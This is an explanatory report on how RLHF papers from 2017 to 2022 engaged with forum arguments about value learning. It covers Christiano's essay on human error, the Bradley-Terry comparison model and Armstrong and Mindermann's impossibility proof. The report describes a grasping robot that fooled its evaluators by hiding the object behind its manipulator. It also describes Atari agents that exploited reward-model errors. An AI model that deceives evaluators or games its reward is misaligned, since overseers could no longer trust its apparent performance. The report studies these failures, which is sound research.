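# How RLHF papers engaged with forum arguments about value learning, 2017 to 2022

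## What the forum writers argued and what the papers set out to do

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their behavior instead of a numerical goal that a programmer writes in advance. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in June 2017 that it could train deep neural networks, and by 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic were using it to turn language models into assistants. During the same years, writers on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites, and on researchers' own blogs discussed value learning, in which an AI system uses data about people to infer what they want instead of being given a written objective. Several of these writers doubted that value learning could work, at least in its most demanding form.

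The two groups overlapped. Paul Christiano, first author of the June 2017 paper, had already published essays on why inferring human preferences is hard. According to AXRP (2021), a podcast that interviewed him, he did alignment research at OpenAI and later ran its language model alignment team. Jacob Steinhardt, who blogged about the same difficulty, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) with Christiano. The paper listed five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. So when a paper Christiano co-wrote leaves out an argument he had made, the omission cannot be explained by ignorance of the argument.

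### How the methods learn from people

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward. Somebody has to supply the reward, and hand-written rewards often go wrong. An agent may exploit a bug in its simulator to score well while doing nothing its designers wanted. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind give this as an example of the degenerate solutions they hope to avoid.

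Reward modeling replaces the reward formula with human judgment. People judge samples of the system's behavior, usually by choosing the better of two. A neural network called the reward model learns from these judgments to give higher scores to the kind of behavior people preferred. Its score serves as the reward, so the system can train on far more attempts than any person could review. RLHF is the whole procedure of collecting judgments, fitting the reward model, and training the policy to score well on it, often repeated with judgments of the new behavior. With language models, the samples are texts, and the trainers usually subtract from the reward a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model.

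Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from people's actions, whereas RLHF learns one from their judgments of samples. In the textbook set-up, as Steinhardt and Evans describe it, the algorithm starts with the possible situations, the actions available in each, and how each action changes the situation. It also has a record of somebody acting, such as an expert driver's steering signals, but not the reward function behind those actions. For each candidate reward function, the algorithm calculates how probable the recorded actions would be if the driver were pursuing that reward, and weights the result by how plausible the candidate was beforehand. Careful lane-keeping would be improbable under a reward for speed alone, so a record of it makes that candidate less plausible.

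That calculation requires an assumption about how people act on what they want, usually that they choose the best action, with some random noise. Such an assumption is a model of human error. RLHF needs one too, because a person comparing two samples can pick the worse one.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) in 2016. It describes a game in which a robot acts alongside a person instead of only observing them. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The robot therefore has a reason to treat the person's actions as evidence about the reward and to hold back or ask when it is unsure, and the person has a reason to demonstrate clearly, even when that takes longer.

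Leike and colleagues frame their problem as how to make agents that behave as their user intends, which is a much narrower goal than capturing humanity's values. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a similar focus in later practice, where researchers motivate and study RLHF as a way to improve performance on particular skills and seldom measure how well a model matches particular values. A paper in this tradition succeeds if people like what the trained system does on the task. The forum writers were asking a question that benchmark results can't answer, which was whether a learned objective would still be safe once a very powerful system was maximizing it.

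### The 2018 essay series

The fullest statement of the forum side is *Value Learning*, a sequence of posts that Rohin Shah edited and partly wrote while at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. He compiled it for the launch of the Alignment Forum, which Pablo, an editor of the EA Forum's wiki, dates to 29 October 2018. Its eighteen posts are in three parts. "Ambitious Value Learning" (six posts) ran from the start of November 2018 to 11 November, "Goals vs Utility Functions" (four) began on 1 December, and "Narrow Value Learning" (eight, counting the conclusion) ran from 10 January to 3 February 2019.

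Ambitious value learning means learning a complete and correct account of human values, one that would be safe for a very powerful system to maximize. In *What is ambitious value learning?* Shah treats it as a proposed answer to the specification problem, the problem of defining the behavior one wants from an AI system, as opposed to computing it. He therefore assumes unlimited computing power and data. Researchers could even put a person into an arbitrarily complicated simulation, with fake memories, and watch what happens. An objection that holds under these assumptions is an objection in principle, but it gives little indication of how badly a method will do on a given task next year.

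The first part contains three such objections, mostly in older posts that Shah reprinted with a short note on each. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano argues that a machine can do better than people only if it knows which of their choices were mistakes, and that nobody has an adequate model of those mistakes. More accurate prediction does not help, because a perfect predictor of human behavior would reproduce all of it, including the mistakes.

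Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that even a complete record of a person's behavior is compatible with any values, given a suitable assumption about how rational the person is. For example, someone who pursues a goal flawlessly acts exactly like someone who pursues the opposite goal and gets every choice wrong.

Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, and later Steinhardt and Evans warn that a wrong model of a person can predict the person's choices well and still get the values wrong. In their example, Alice has nine days to write a paper and keeps putting it off. After six days, an algorithm that models her as a rational agent with some random noise is very confident that she does not care about the paper.

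In the second part of the series, Shah questions the framework that made all this seem necessary. He argues that designers need not build an AI system to maximize a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes), and that the demand for coherent choices does not force an advanced system to do so.

He had once held the opposite view. In an interview with AXRP (2020), he recalled that he took up IRL on joining the Berkeley center because he expected a superintelligent system to look like a maximizer of expected utility. He had therefore thought it should be given the right utility function, and that watching people was a natural way to find one. He said he no longer agreed with this. If he was right to change his mind, the three objections of the first part are still sound, but they matter less because they count against only one design for a safe system.

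Later technical work has both supported and limited the warning about wrong models. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate begin by observing that the most common models of behavior in IRL are too simple to describe people accurately. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that small biases, if an adversary chooses them, can make the error in the inferred reward arbitrarily large. It also shows that, under assumptions it defends as reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most linearly with the error in the human model. If those assumptions hold, a roughly correct model of people might be good enough. Whether they hold is an empirical question, which the forum posts do not settle because they argue in principle.

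Much of the series was already old when it appeared, so each argument has two dates, one for when it was first made and one for when it appeared in the series. The difference matters for judging which arguments researchers could have known about when they wrote a paper.

| Post | Writer | First published | In the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* | Christiano | by October 2015 | by 5 November 2018 |
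| *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* | Christiano | October 2015 | January 2019 |
| *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* | Steinhardt | early 2017 | between 5 and 9 November 2018 |
| *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Steinhardt and Evans | early 2017 | 9 November 2018 |
| *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* | Armstrong | 13 October 2017 | by 5 November 2018 |

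Some of these dates are only bounds. The first reprints were online by 5 November, when Shah (2018) summarized them in *Alignment Newsletter #31*. Christiano's goal inference essay probably dates from October 2015 or earlier, because an essay from that month seems to refer to it.

A paper from June 2017 could therefore have drawn on Christiano's essays and both of Steinhardt's posts, but not on Armstrong's, which came out four months later, or on the series, which came later still. DeepMind's agenda is dated 19 November 2018, eight days after the first part of the series ended and before Shah had published any of the second, so it can hardly be faulted for not citing the series. It could have addressed the arguments in the first part, though, because all the reprinted posts had been online for more than a year.

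### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Shah's third part turns to a more modest aim, narrow value learning, which he defines in *What is narrow value learning?* as producing the behavior people want in some limited domain, without expecting it to carry over to novel circumstances. Its simplest form is imitation, which can do no better than the person imitated. Learning from people's preferences over behavior can do better, Shah points out, because a supervisor can often tell whether something was done well even if she could not have done it herself. He classes nearly all work on preference learning, and most work on IRL, as narrow.

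Christiano had defined narrow value learning differently, as learning a person's instrumental goals and values, the things the person wants for the sake of something else. A commenter noted that a system that only copies actions would count as narrow under Shah's definition but not Christiano's. Shah replied that he had deliberately broadened the term and thought both definitions described the same thing. Under either definition, the reward models in the RLHF papers count as narrow.

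If the objections concern ambitious value learning, and RLHF was never an attempt at it, then its developers had no obligation to answer them. This defense works well for the simulated robots and Atari games of the 2017 paper. Christiano himself conceded that in a sufficiently narrow domain people behave almost rationally and a simple error model is about right. He thought the approach could work for driving from one place to another, but did not expect it to work for designing a city or running a company.

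But narrowness comes in degrees. Shah ranks systems by the range of inputs on which they behave sensibly, from one that learns what food somebody likes to one that works out a person's life goals and helps achieve them. If the range covers every possible input, narrow value learning becomes ambitious value learning plus some way of putting it into practice. An assistant that answers whatever its users type is much closer to that extreme than a system that plays Atari. The same defense is therefore weaker for later papers in 2022 than it was in 2017.

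### Counting citations and grading engagement

A forum argument can reach a paper by several routes, and a single total would not show which, so this report counts four classes of source separately. Forum posts are those on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, the EA Forum and Arbital (a site for explanatory articles). Blog essays are those on a researcher's own site. Technical reports come from alignment organizations, such as the 2015 report on value learning by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The last class is preprints and peer-reviewed papers that present a forum argument, such as the one Armstrong and Sören Mindermann based on Armstrong's post.

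Some of these texts exist in several copies, which complicates the count. Christiano's goal inference essay is on his blog, on the Alignment Forum, and on Arbital as *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, under the parent page "Paul Christiano's AI control blog". Besides the reprint, Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* has two copies from October 2017, one a crosspost of the other. A citation's class depends on where the reference list says the text appeared, and copies of one text count once. A paper can therefore draw heavily on forum writing and still be counted as citing no forum posts.

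Peer review may also matter, because reviewers and page limits can affect what authors cite. The 2017 preference-learning paper passed peer review, as did Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, OpenAI's 2020 paper on summarization, and the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model. A study of overoptimization, which means pushing the reward model's score so high that quality by the true standard falls, also passed. It came out as a preprint in October 2022 and at a conference the next year. The papers that remained preprints were DeepMind's agenda, the 2018 papers on amplification and debate (two schemes for helping people judge work too hard for them to check unaided), OpenAI's 2019 paper on tuning language models, and Anthropic's 2021 and 2022 papers on its assistants.

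This report sorts engagement into four grades. One is citation, which means that a paper names the source of an argument. For example, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) names Shah's 2018 writing in a list of critics of the preference-based approach.

A paper restates an argument if it makes the same point without naming anyone. A reader did this in a comment on the first post of Shah's series. He objected that many different goals fit the same human actions, and that any rule for choosing among them would itself have to be specified, probably wrongly. Shah replied that the next four posts made almost exactly these points. The reader had evidently reached them on his own, or at least without consulting those posts, so restatement is weak evidence of borrowing.

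A paper sets an argument aside if it declares the matter out of scope. Shah did the same when a commenter objected that people with different experiences end up with different values, and asked whether the series would address this. Shah said he was not planning to.

An argument is absent if the paper does not mention it. We then have to ask whether the authors could have seen it and whether they were likely to have. Some machine learning researchers did read the series. Garriga Alonso (2019), in *Ambitious Value Learning*, announced a session on its first part at Cambridge's engineering department for 13 February 2019, ten days after the conclusion was posted. Armstrong had not yet published his argument when the June 2017 paper appeared, so we can't infer anything from its absence there. Christiano's essay on human error was by then at least twenty months old, so the authors could have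 seen it.

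## The 2017 preference-learning paper and its model of human error

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) assumed that the people judging its robots would answer at random 10% of the time. The paper covered this assumption in two sentences, in a list of adjustments to its algorithm. Christiano had already argued, in his essay on goal inference, that the assumption about human mistakes is the most important part of any method that tries to improve on what people do. The tasks were simple enough that the assumption made little difference to the results, but it would matter much more for the powerful systems that the researchers cited as their long-term motivation.

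"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" is about training agents on tasks for which nobody can write a good reward formula, such as scrambling an egg. Demonstrations can sometimes replace the formula, but people find it hard to demonstrate movements for a many-jointed robot whose body is nothing like theirs. Rewarding the agent directly as it acts would take a person hundreds or thousands of hours, so the researchers trained a reward model instead.

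### From comparisons to a reward

Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts and adjusts its policy to increase the reward that the current reward model predicts. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and marks one clip as better, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the researchers discard the pair. The reward model trains on the answers collected so far. Most labelers were contractors, who took three to five seconds per pair on average. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

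To learn from these answers, the reward model needs a rule that connects reward to choice. Write R(A) for the total reward that the model assigns to clip A, and R(B) for clip B. The researchers assumed that the probability of a person preferring A is

P = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Only the difference D = R(A) − R(B) matters, so the formula simplifies to P = 1 / (1 + exp(−D)). The model predicts that people will choose A half the time if D is 0 and 88% of the time if D is 2.

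Training then adjusts the rewards to make people's actual answers as probable as possible. The penalty for each answer is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the sum of these penalties is the cross-entropy loss. If the difference in reward is 2 in A's favor, the penalty is 0.13 for an answer of A and 2.13 for an answer of B. A tie counts as half an answer for each. The loss is lowest when the predicted percentages match the observed ones, so if people choose A in 88 of 100 such pairs, training brings the difference to about 2.

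Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, kept the assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time. They wrote the new probability as 0.9P + 0.05, where P is the probability from the original formula and 0.05 is each clip's share of the random answers. Under this assumption, a reward difference of 2 gives a probability of 84% instead of 88%, and the probability never exceeds 95%, however large the difference.

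Christiano and colleagues made this change because, they said, people make errors at a constant rate, even when one clip is far better than the other. The original formula allows for almost no errors in such cases. At a difference of 10, one careless click would add a penalty of 10, which the model could reduce only by distorting the rewards. The new formula cuts the penalty to 3. It treats both clips alike, moving every prediction towards 50% but never past it, so it cannot change which clip the model predicts people will prefer.

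### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

The first experiments used tasks that already had a reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to score it. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human answers were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. For comparison, the researchers also used answers from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful. Human answers worked better than the program's on a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because people were instructed to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

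Seven Atari games were harder, though with 5,500 human answers the agent improved substantially on most of them. On Q\*bert it never got past the first level. The agent often did only as well with human answers as with 40% fewer answers from the program. The preprint's possible explanations include labeling errors, inconsistency between contractors, and the uneven pace of their work. Christiano and colleagues left these explanations out of the NIPS conference version but kept the suggestion that short clips of Q\*bert are confusing to judge.

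In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post announcing the work, Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray described how a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task with no existing reward. It learned from 900 answers, which took less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. They had also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand. The formula worked, but they thought the resulting backflip was much less elegant.

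The method failed when the researchers gathered all the answers at the start of training. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explain in *Learning through human feedback* that the agent later reaches situations the answers don't cover. If the reward model predicts too high a reward there, the agent learns to exploit the error. Human mistakes did not cause the failure in the paper's own tests, where the program supplied the labels. The remedy was to keep collecting answers throughout training, so that the comparisons would include the agent's new behavior.

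### Why predicting people is not enough

In Pong, the reward model lacked data, and more data fixed the problem. Christiano's essay is about a problem that would remain even with unlimited data. Shah put the essay second in *Value Learning*, right after the post that defines ambitious value learning.

Christiano poses the problem in what he calls an easy form. A system with unlimited computing power has a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He argues that to do better than the person, the system has to depart from the table wherever an entry is a mistake. The table does not mark the mistakes, so the system also needs a model of human error. Machine learning normally chooses between models by how accurately they predict. Predictive accuracy cannot pick out the right model of error,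 because two models can predict the same behavior and disagree about which parts of it are mistakes.

Christiano doubts that writing the model of error by hand would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behavior, because people are not rational agents with some noise added. Evolution shaped the processes behind their decisions, so a principled answer to what the brain is optimizing might well be reproductive success, which is not the answer researchers want. He thinks cognitive science might solve the problem but is more likely to show that the question was badly defined.

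A commenter on the reprint suggested that in the hardest cases, where a preference is undefined or very uncertain, the system could try to maximize the person's agency instead. That might help when the system can detect its own uncertainty, but it would not help when the system is confident and wrong.

The essay is mostly about systems that observe people acting, but its argument also applies to comparisons, because giving a judgment is a kind of behavior. The lookup table includes the answer a person would give to every possible pair of clips. Since people can often judge what they cannot do, a system trained on those answers can act better than the person, but it has no basis for judging better.

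### An error that more labels cannot remove

Suppose labelers compare two clips of a robot picking up a cup. Clip A is slightly worse than clip B by the standard they would endorse if they saw everything, so the true difference is −0.5. But the robot moves more smoothly in A, and labelers overvalue smoothness by 1, so they choose as if the difference were −0.5 + 1 = +0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, they choose A 62% of the time, instead of the 38% expected without the bias. If 10% of answers are random, they choose A 61% of the time with the bias and 39% without it.

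The reward model is fitted only to the answers, so it estimates a difference of +0.5 and ranks the worse clip higher. The estimate typically falls within about 0.2 of +0.5 with 100 answers on pairs like this one, and within about 0.02 with 10,000. More labels therefore make the estimate more precise without correcting the ranking. Testing the model on fresh comparisons would not expose the error either, because the same labelers would answer with the same bias, and the model would predict their answers about as well as any model could. The 10% term does not correct the bias, because it allows for errors that favor neither clip and this bias favors A.

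Researchers could correct the fit by subtracting 1 whenever the robot moves smoothly. But they couldn't tell from the answers alone whether the correction is right, because labelers who really value smoothness that much would give the same answers as labelers who overrate it. Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves a far more general version of this point.

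The 2017 team had already encountered a bias of this kind. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to fool its evaluators by placing its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Amodei, Christiano and Ray wrote that the algorithm's performance is only as good as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct. The team solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge. This reduced the evaluators' bias instead of modeling it, which works well if somebody has noticed the mistake and knows what the labelers are failing to see. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a later theoretical paper, calls this sort of failure deceptive inflation. It also explores modeling what the evaluators believe, which amounts to building a model of human error.

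Another option is to learn the biases from data, which requires some extra assumption. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated people who moved around a grid collecting rewards. Some planned only a few steps ahead, and others were overconfident that their moves would succeed. A neural network had to learn how these simulated people turned a reward into a plan, so that it could infer the reward from their behavior. The researchers had to assume either that they knew the reward on some of the tasks or that the simulated people were close to optimal.

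Learning the bias could give better results than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned worse than an exact algorithm, and this loss outweighed the gain from learning the bias. The result gives Christiano's pessimism only limited support. Better networks might remove the planning loss, but the method would still need an assumption from outside the data.

### What the paper cited

The 2017 paper contains none of the essay's argument, and the preprint's 39 references include no forum posts or blog essays. Christiano and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), a 2016 *Scientific American* article by Stuart Russell, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for the concern that AI systems' objectives may not match human values. They also cite a workshop paper that Leike wrote with Owain Evans, who also wrote with Steinhardt about wrong models of people, but only when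 discussing how to choose which clips to ask about.

The 2017 paper cites a magazine article, which is hardly more academic than a researcher's blog essay, so its citations were not simply restricted to peer-reviewed work. Peer review did not rule out citing the essay either, since Shah and colleagues cited it, with the date 2015, in a paper at a leading machine learning conference two years later.

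The concern about misalignment therefore counts as cited, though from sources outside the forums. The argument about mistakes does not appear in the paper. The 10% assumption does not restate it, because random error of this sort is one of the simple models that the essay calls inadequate. OpenAI's post, which is separate from the paper, restates part of the argument in its remark about the evaluator's intuition.

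A good defense of the omission is that judging a backflip requires no theory of human error. OpenAI described the backflip in its post as simple to judge but challenging to specify. Anyone can see whether the robot turned over and landed on its foot, and the researchers judged this task themselves. For the games and most of the standard robot tasks, contractors judged the clips using written criteria. On one task, for example, they were to prefer the clip in which the robot's center moved further to the right. The contractors were applying someone else's standard, and the researchers could check the outcome against the true reward.

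In the essay, Christiano makes an exception for narrow domains. He also calls learning from users a particularly promising approach to AI safety, partly because researchers can start building such systems immediately, and he grants that it is reasonable to deal with the problem of mistakes when it comes up. The 2017 paper looks like a natural next step from these views, although Christiano's own account of his motives dates from 2023.

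But the defense applies better to the experiments than to the reasons for doing them. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes communicating "our actual objectives" to agents as a significant step towards addressing misalignment, and it ends with the hope that powerful systems will serve complex human values. The essay predicts trouble under those conditions, and the paper could easily have acknowledged this in a sentence. The paper's definition of the task also makes the difficulty easy to miss. It defines the agent's goal as producing behavior that the person prefers, so if a labeler consistently prefers the wrong clip, that clip counts as correct.

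### Demonstrations and label noise in Atari

In November 2018 Ibarz and colleagues, including Leike, Legg and Amodei from the 2017 paper but not Christiano, extended the method. In a difficult game, an agent exploring at random rarely does anything worth comparing, and comparisons provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour. The researchers therefore had the agent first imitate an expert's recorded play, then improve on it using a reward model trained on comparisons.

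They tested this on nine Atari games with up to 6,800 labels, mostly from a program that knew the game's score. The combination beat imitation alone in seven games and reached superhuman scores in two. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons without demonstrations produced no progress.

A further experiment repeated the Pong failure in a more controlled form. The researchers took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse, because they found behavior that raised the predicted reward while the true score fell sharply.

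When the reward model kept learning alongside the agent, new comparisons corrected such errors. The researchers found no lasting exploitation and concluded that continuing feedback is effective against it in Atari. Feedback works only if labelers recognize the bad behavior, which is usually easy in Atari but was not easy with the grasping robot.

Ibarz and colleagues analyzed human error more closely than the 2017 paper had. They distinguished labeling mistakes from cases where a labeler's idea of good play differs from the game's score. To study mistakes, they made a simulated labeler give wrong answers at various rates. Their human labelers had made mistakes in 5% to 10% of cases. Errors at that rate did little harm in most games but badly hurt performance on Montezuma's Revenge.

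The second problem also hurt the agent's performance. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labeler marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not penalize death, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the labeler cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and so sometimes rewarded the agent for dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. The labeler also favored clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in some direction, probably to encourage it, but this trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behavior.

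These errors are systematic, like the taste for smoothness in the example. Ibarz and colleagues also used the 10% term, but it did not correct the errors. The researchers could identify them because they could compare the learned reward with the game's score. They do not discuss what to do when no such score exists, which is the case Christiano's essay is about.

The 2018 paper restates part of the essay's argument, but its 57 references include no forum posts or blog essays. Ibarz and colleagues credit a 2017 conference paper by James MacGlashan and others for the observation that people are bad at shaping rewards. For reward hacking, they cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Tom Everitt's doctoral thesis. They do not cite Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, which had been available as a preprint since December 2017. Armstrong and Mindermann's acknowledgments thank Leike and Legg, who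 probably knew of the work at some point, but the acknowledgments do not show whether they had seen it before November 2018.

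## The proof that behavior alone does not reveal preferences

Ibarz and colleagues could check their labelers against a game's score, but researchers can usually observe only people's behavior. Stuart Armstrong argued in October 2017 that behavior alone, however much one records, cannot show which parts of it are errors. He and Sören Mindermann turned the argument into a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which appeared at NeurIPS in December 2018. The theorem applies to RLHF because a labeler's answer to a comparison is also behavior. RLHF avoids this conclusion by assuming in advance how people's answers depend on what they want, and how safe that assumption is depends on the task.

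### From a forum post to a conference paper

Armstrong's post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, begins with H, a simple machine that keeps pressing one button. If an outsider presses a switch, H changes to a second button, and pressing the switch again changes it back. Even someone who reads H's complete program cannot tell from it what H wants. Perhaps H wants to press the first button, and the switch works like coercive brain surgery. Perhaps H wants to press the second, and the switch frees it from annoying social obligations. Or the switch may change which button H enjoys, in which case H always does what it wants.

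A reader commenting on another copy of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* objected that it makes no sense to ask about the values of something as simple as H. The reader compared H to a retractable pen, which also changes what it does when somebody presses a button, though nobody asks about its values. Armstrong replied that many human values are like H's, swayed by random considerations that may or may not be relevant to them.

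In the following weeks Armstrong posted about detecting manipulation and about the extra assumptions that might solve the problem. Both topics became sections of a December preprint by Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*. The preprint added a review of earlier work on IRL, a bound on how badly a system could do, and a longer argument about simplicity. Its introduction mentions tasks such as driving cars, planning cities and helping to run companies, much the same examples as in Christiano's essay on goal inference. The reference list includes neither that essay nor Armstrong's post, though the conference version thanks Christiano.

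The conference version also made a more cautious claim than the draft that the referees read. The draft offered a proof that the true account of a person is more complex than certain absurd alternatives. One referee objected that the proof relied on a strong assumption that the draft did not justify. The authors' reply persuaded the referee to raise the score, but the published paper presents the claim as a conjecture, supported by informal arguments.

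Shah reprinted Armstrong's post in the 2018 essay series a month before the conference, but the reprint stops at the remark that IRL seems bound to fail. In the original, Armstrong continues for two more paragraphs. He points out that people do judge each other's desires and irrationality, and asks what assumptions they must be making to do so. One commenter understandably read the shorter version as a rejection of IRL. Armstrong replied that he wanted to make IRL work and was looking for a way around his own result.

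### How the proof works

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as two parts. The reward function, R, assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much the person wants to take it. The planner, p, turns a reward function into behavior and contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The resulting behavior is the policy, π, which lists what the person does in every situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person if p(R) = π.

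A learning system can observe only the person's behavior, π, and the proof generously assumes that the system already knows all of it. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. That pair is compatible with π, so every reward function fits the person's behavior perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann call this step trivial.

Suppose that Maria can have tea or coffee each morning and always takes tea. At least four accounts of her fit.

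| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What Maria wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational: takes the drink with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Fully anti-rational: takes the drink with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Coffee, but she always chooses wrongly |
| Indifferent: takes tea whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Habitual: takes tea unless coffee is better by more than 2 | 0 | 1 | Coffee, but habit wins |

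All four explanations predict tea every morning, so observing a thousand more mornings would not help us choose between them. Observing Maria elsewhere would not solve the problem either. If she drinks coffee at her sister's house, some of these planners need revising, but every reward function can still be paired with a planner that produces tea at home and coffee at her sister's.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later forum post by one of the proof's authors, contrasts this with physics. If two physical theories make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one people use. But it matters which explanation of Maria's behavior is right, because a machine that brings her breakfast should bring tea if she is rational and coffee if she is a creature of habit.

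Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible harm by regret, the reward that the best policy would collect minus the reward that the machine's policy collects. A reward function R and its opposite, −R, show how large regret can be. If the machine's policy collects V under R, it collects −V under −R. Let M be the most that any policy could collect under R, and N the most under −R. The machine's regret is M − V if the person wants R, and N + V if the person wants −R. These add up to M + N whatever the machine does, so at least one of them must be half of M + N or more.

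If we choose the R that makes M + N largest, this sum is the greatest regret any policy could have under any reward. Every policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that sum. Since R and −R both fit the person's behavior, knowing that behavior does not improve the guarantee.

The referee who questioned the simplicity proof also pointed out that this part was not new. Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved essentially the same theorem in May 2017 for agents that see a distorted version of their true reward. One of those colleagues, Shane Legg, also co-wrote the preference-learning paper of June 2017, so at least one of its authors knew a closely related argument before Armstrong posted his.

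### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong at first thought this might work for inferring preferences. He measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

Take the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is. One short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function, gives π. A few more lines then turn π into any of three absurd pairs, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate:

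- For the indifferent pair, the planner ignores its input and outputs π, and every reward is 0.
- For the fully rational pair, the reward is 1 for whatever action π prescribes and 0 for any other, and the planner takes the action with the highest reward.
- For the fully anti-rational pair, the program puts a minus sign in front of the rational planner and another in front of its reward.

None of these pairs can be more than a few lines longer than the simplest compatible pair, so a preference for short programs will not eliminate them. Applying the two minus signs to the true pair also produces a pair with the opposite reward, the same behavior and almost the same length, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person most wants from what they most want to avoid.

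The paper proves this much, provided that the programming language can express the extra steps briefly. It also conjectures that the true pair is considerably longer than the absurd ones, so that a preference for simplicity would count against it. The authors' main reason is that a true account has to say how strong each bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to get such quantities right, including the strength of Maria's habit. The authors also point out that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for separating desires from mistakes. The conjecture seems likely to be true, but the problem of opposite rewards would remain even if it were false.

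Machine learning penalizes complicated models with regularization instead of Kolmogorov complexity, which is less practical. In his introduction to the reprint of Armstrong's post, Shah warned that the proof does not clearly apply to regularization in general, though he thought it suggested that regularization would fail too.

### Asking people, or looking inside them

Asking Maria what she wants would not get around the theorem, because her answer is also behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a similar case, in which a contestant in a spelling bee gets a letter wrong, swears, calls himself an idiot, and looks at his feet. Anybody watching would conclude that he had wanted to spell the word correctly, but these reactions are behavior too, so the theorem covers them.

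To treat shame and regret as signs of a mistake, a system needs what the authors call a normative assumption, which favors some compatible pairs over others. Here the assumption would be that shame and regret show what a person wanted. The system cannot learn this from observations, because all compatible pairs predict the same ones. The assumption also needs careful limits, because a machine that simply minimized expressions of regret would be useless.

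An observer could also try to infer a person's preferences from how they reach decisions. In a poker example, Alice has a strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if his were stronger. She calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. For this hand, the two reward functions are opposites. Her call fits both, but an observer could tell which is right from her reasoning if they could identify which step estimates the cards and which interprets Bob's manner. In a human brain, that would require knowing what the parts represent, which requires further assumptions.

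### Comparisons are behavior too

The theorem covers the comparisons used in RLHF. The situation is a pair of clips, the action is the labeler's answer, and the planner is whatever process leads from the labeler's preferences to that answer. Armstrong and Mindermann state the theorem for people who always do the same thing in the same situation. Labelers are inconsistent, but the theorem still applies to them because a planner that ignores the reward can output a probability for each answer instead of a single choice.

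RLHF avoids the theorem's conclusion by fixing the planner before using any data. Christiano and colleagues assumed that answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula, except for 10% that are random. With the planner fixed, the answers determine how much better one clip is than another.

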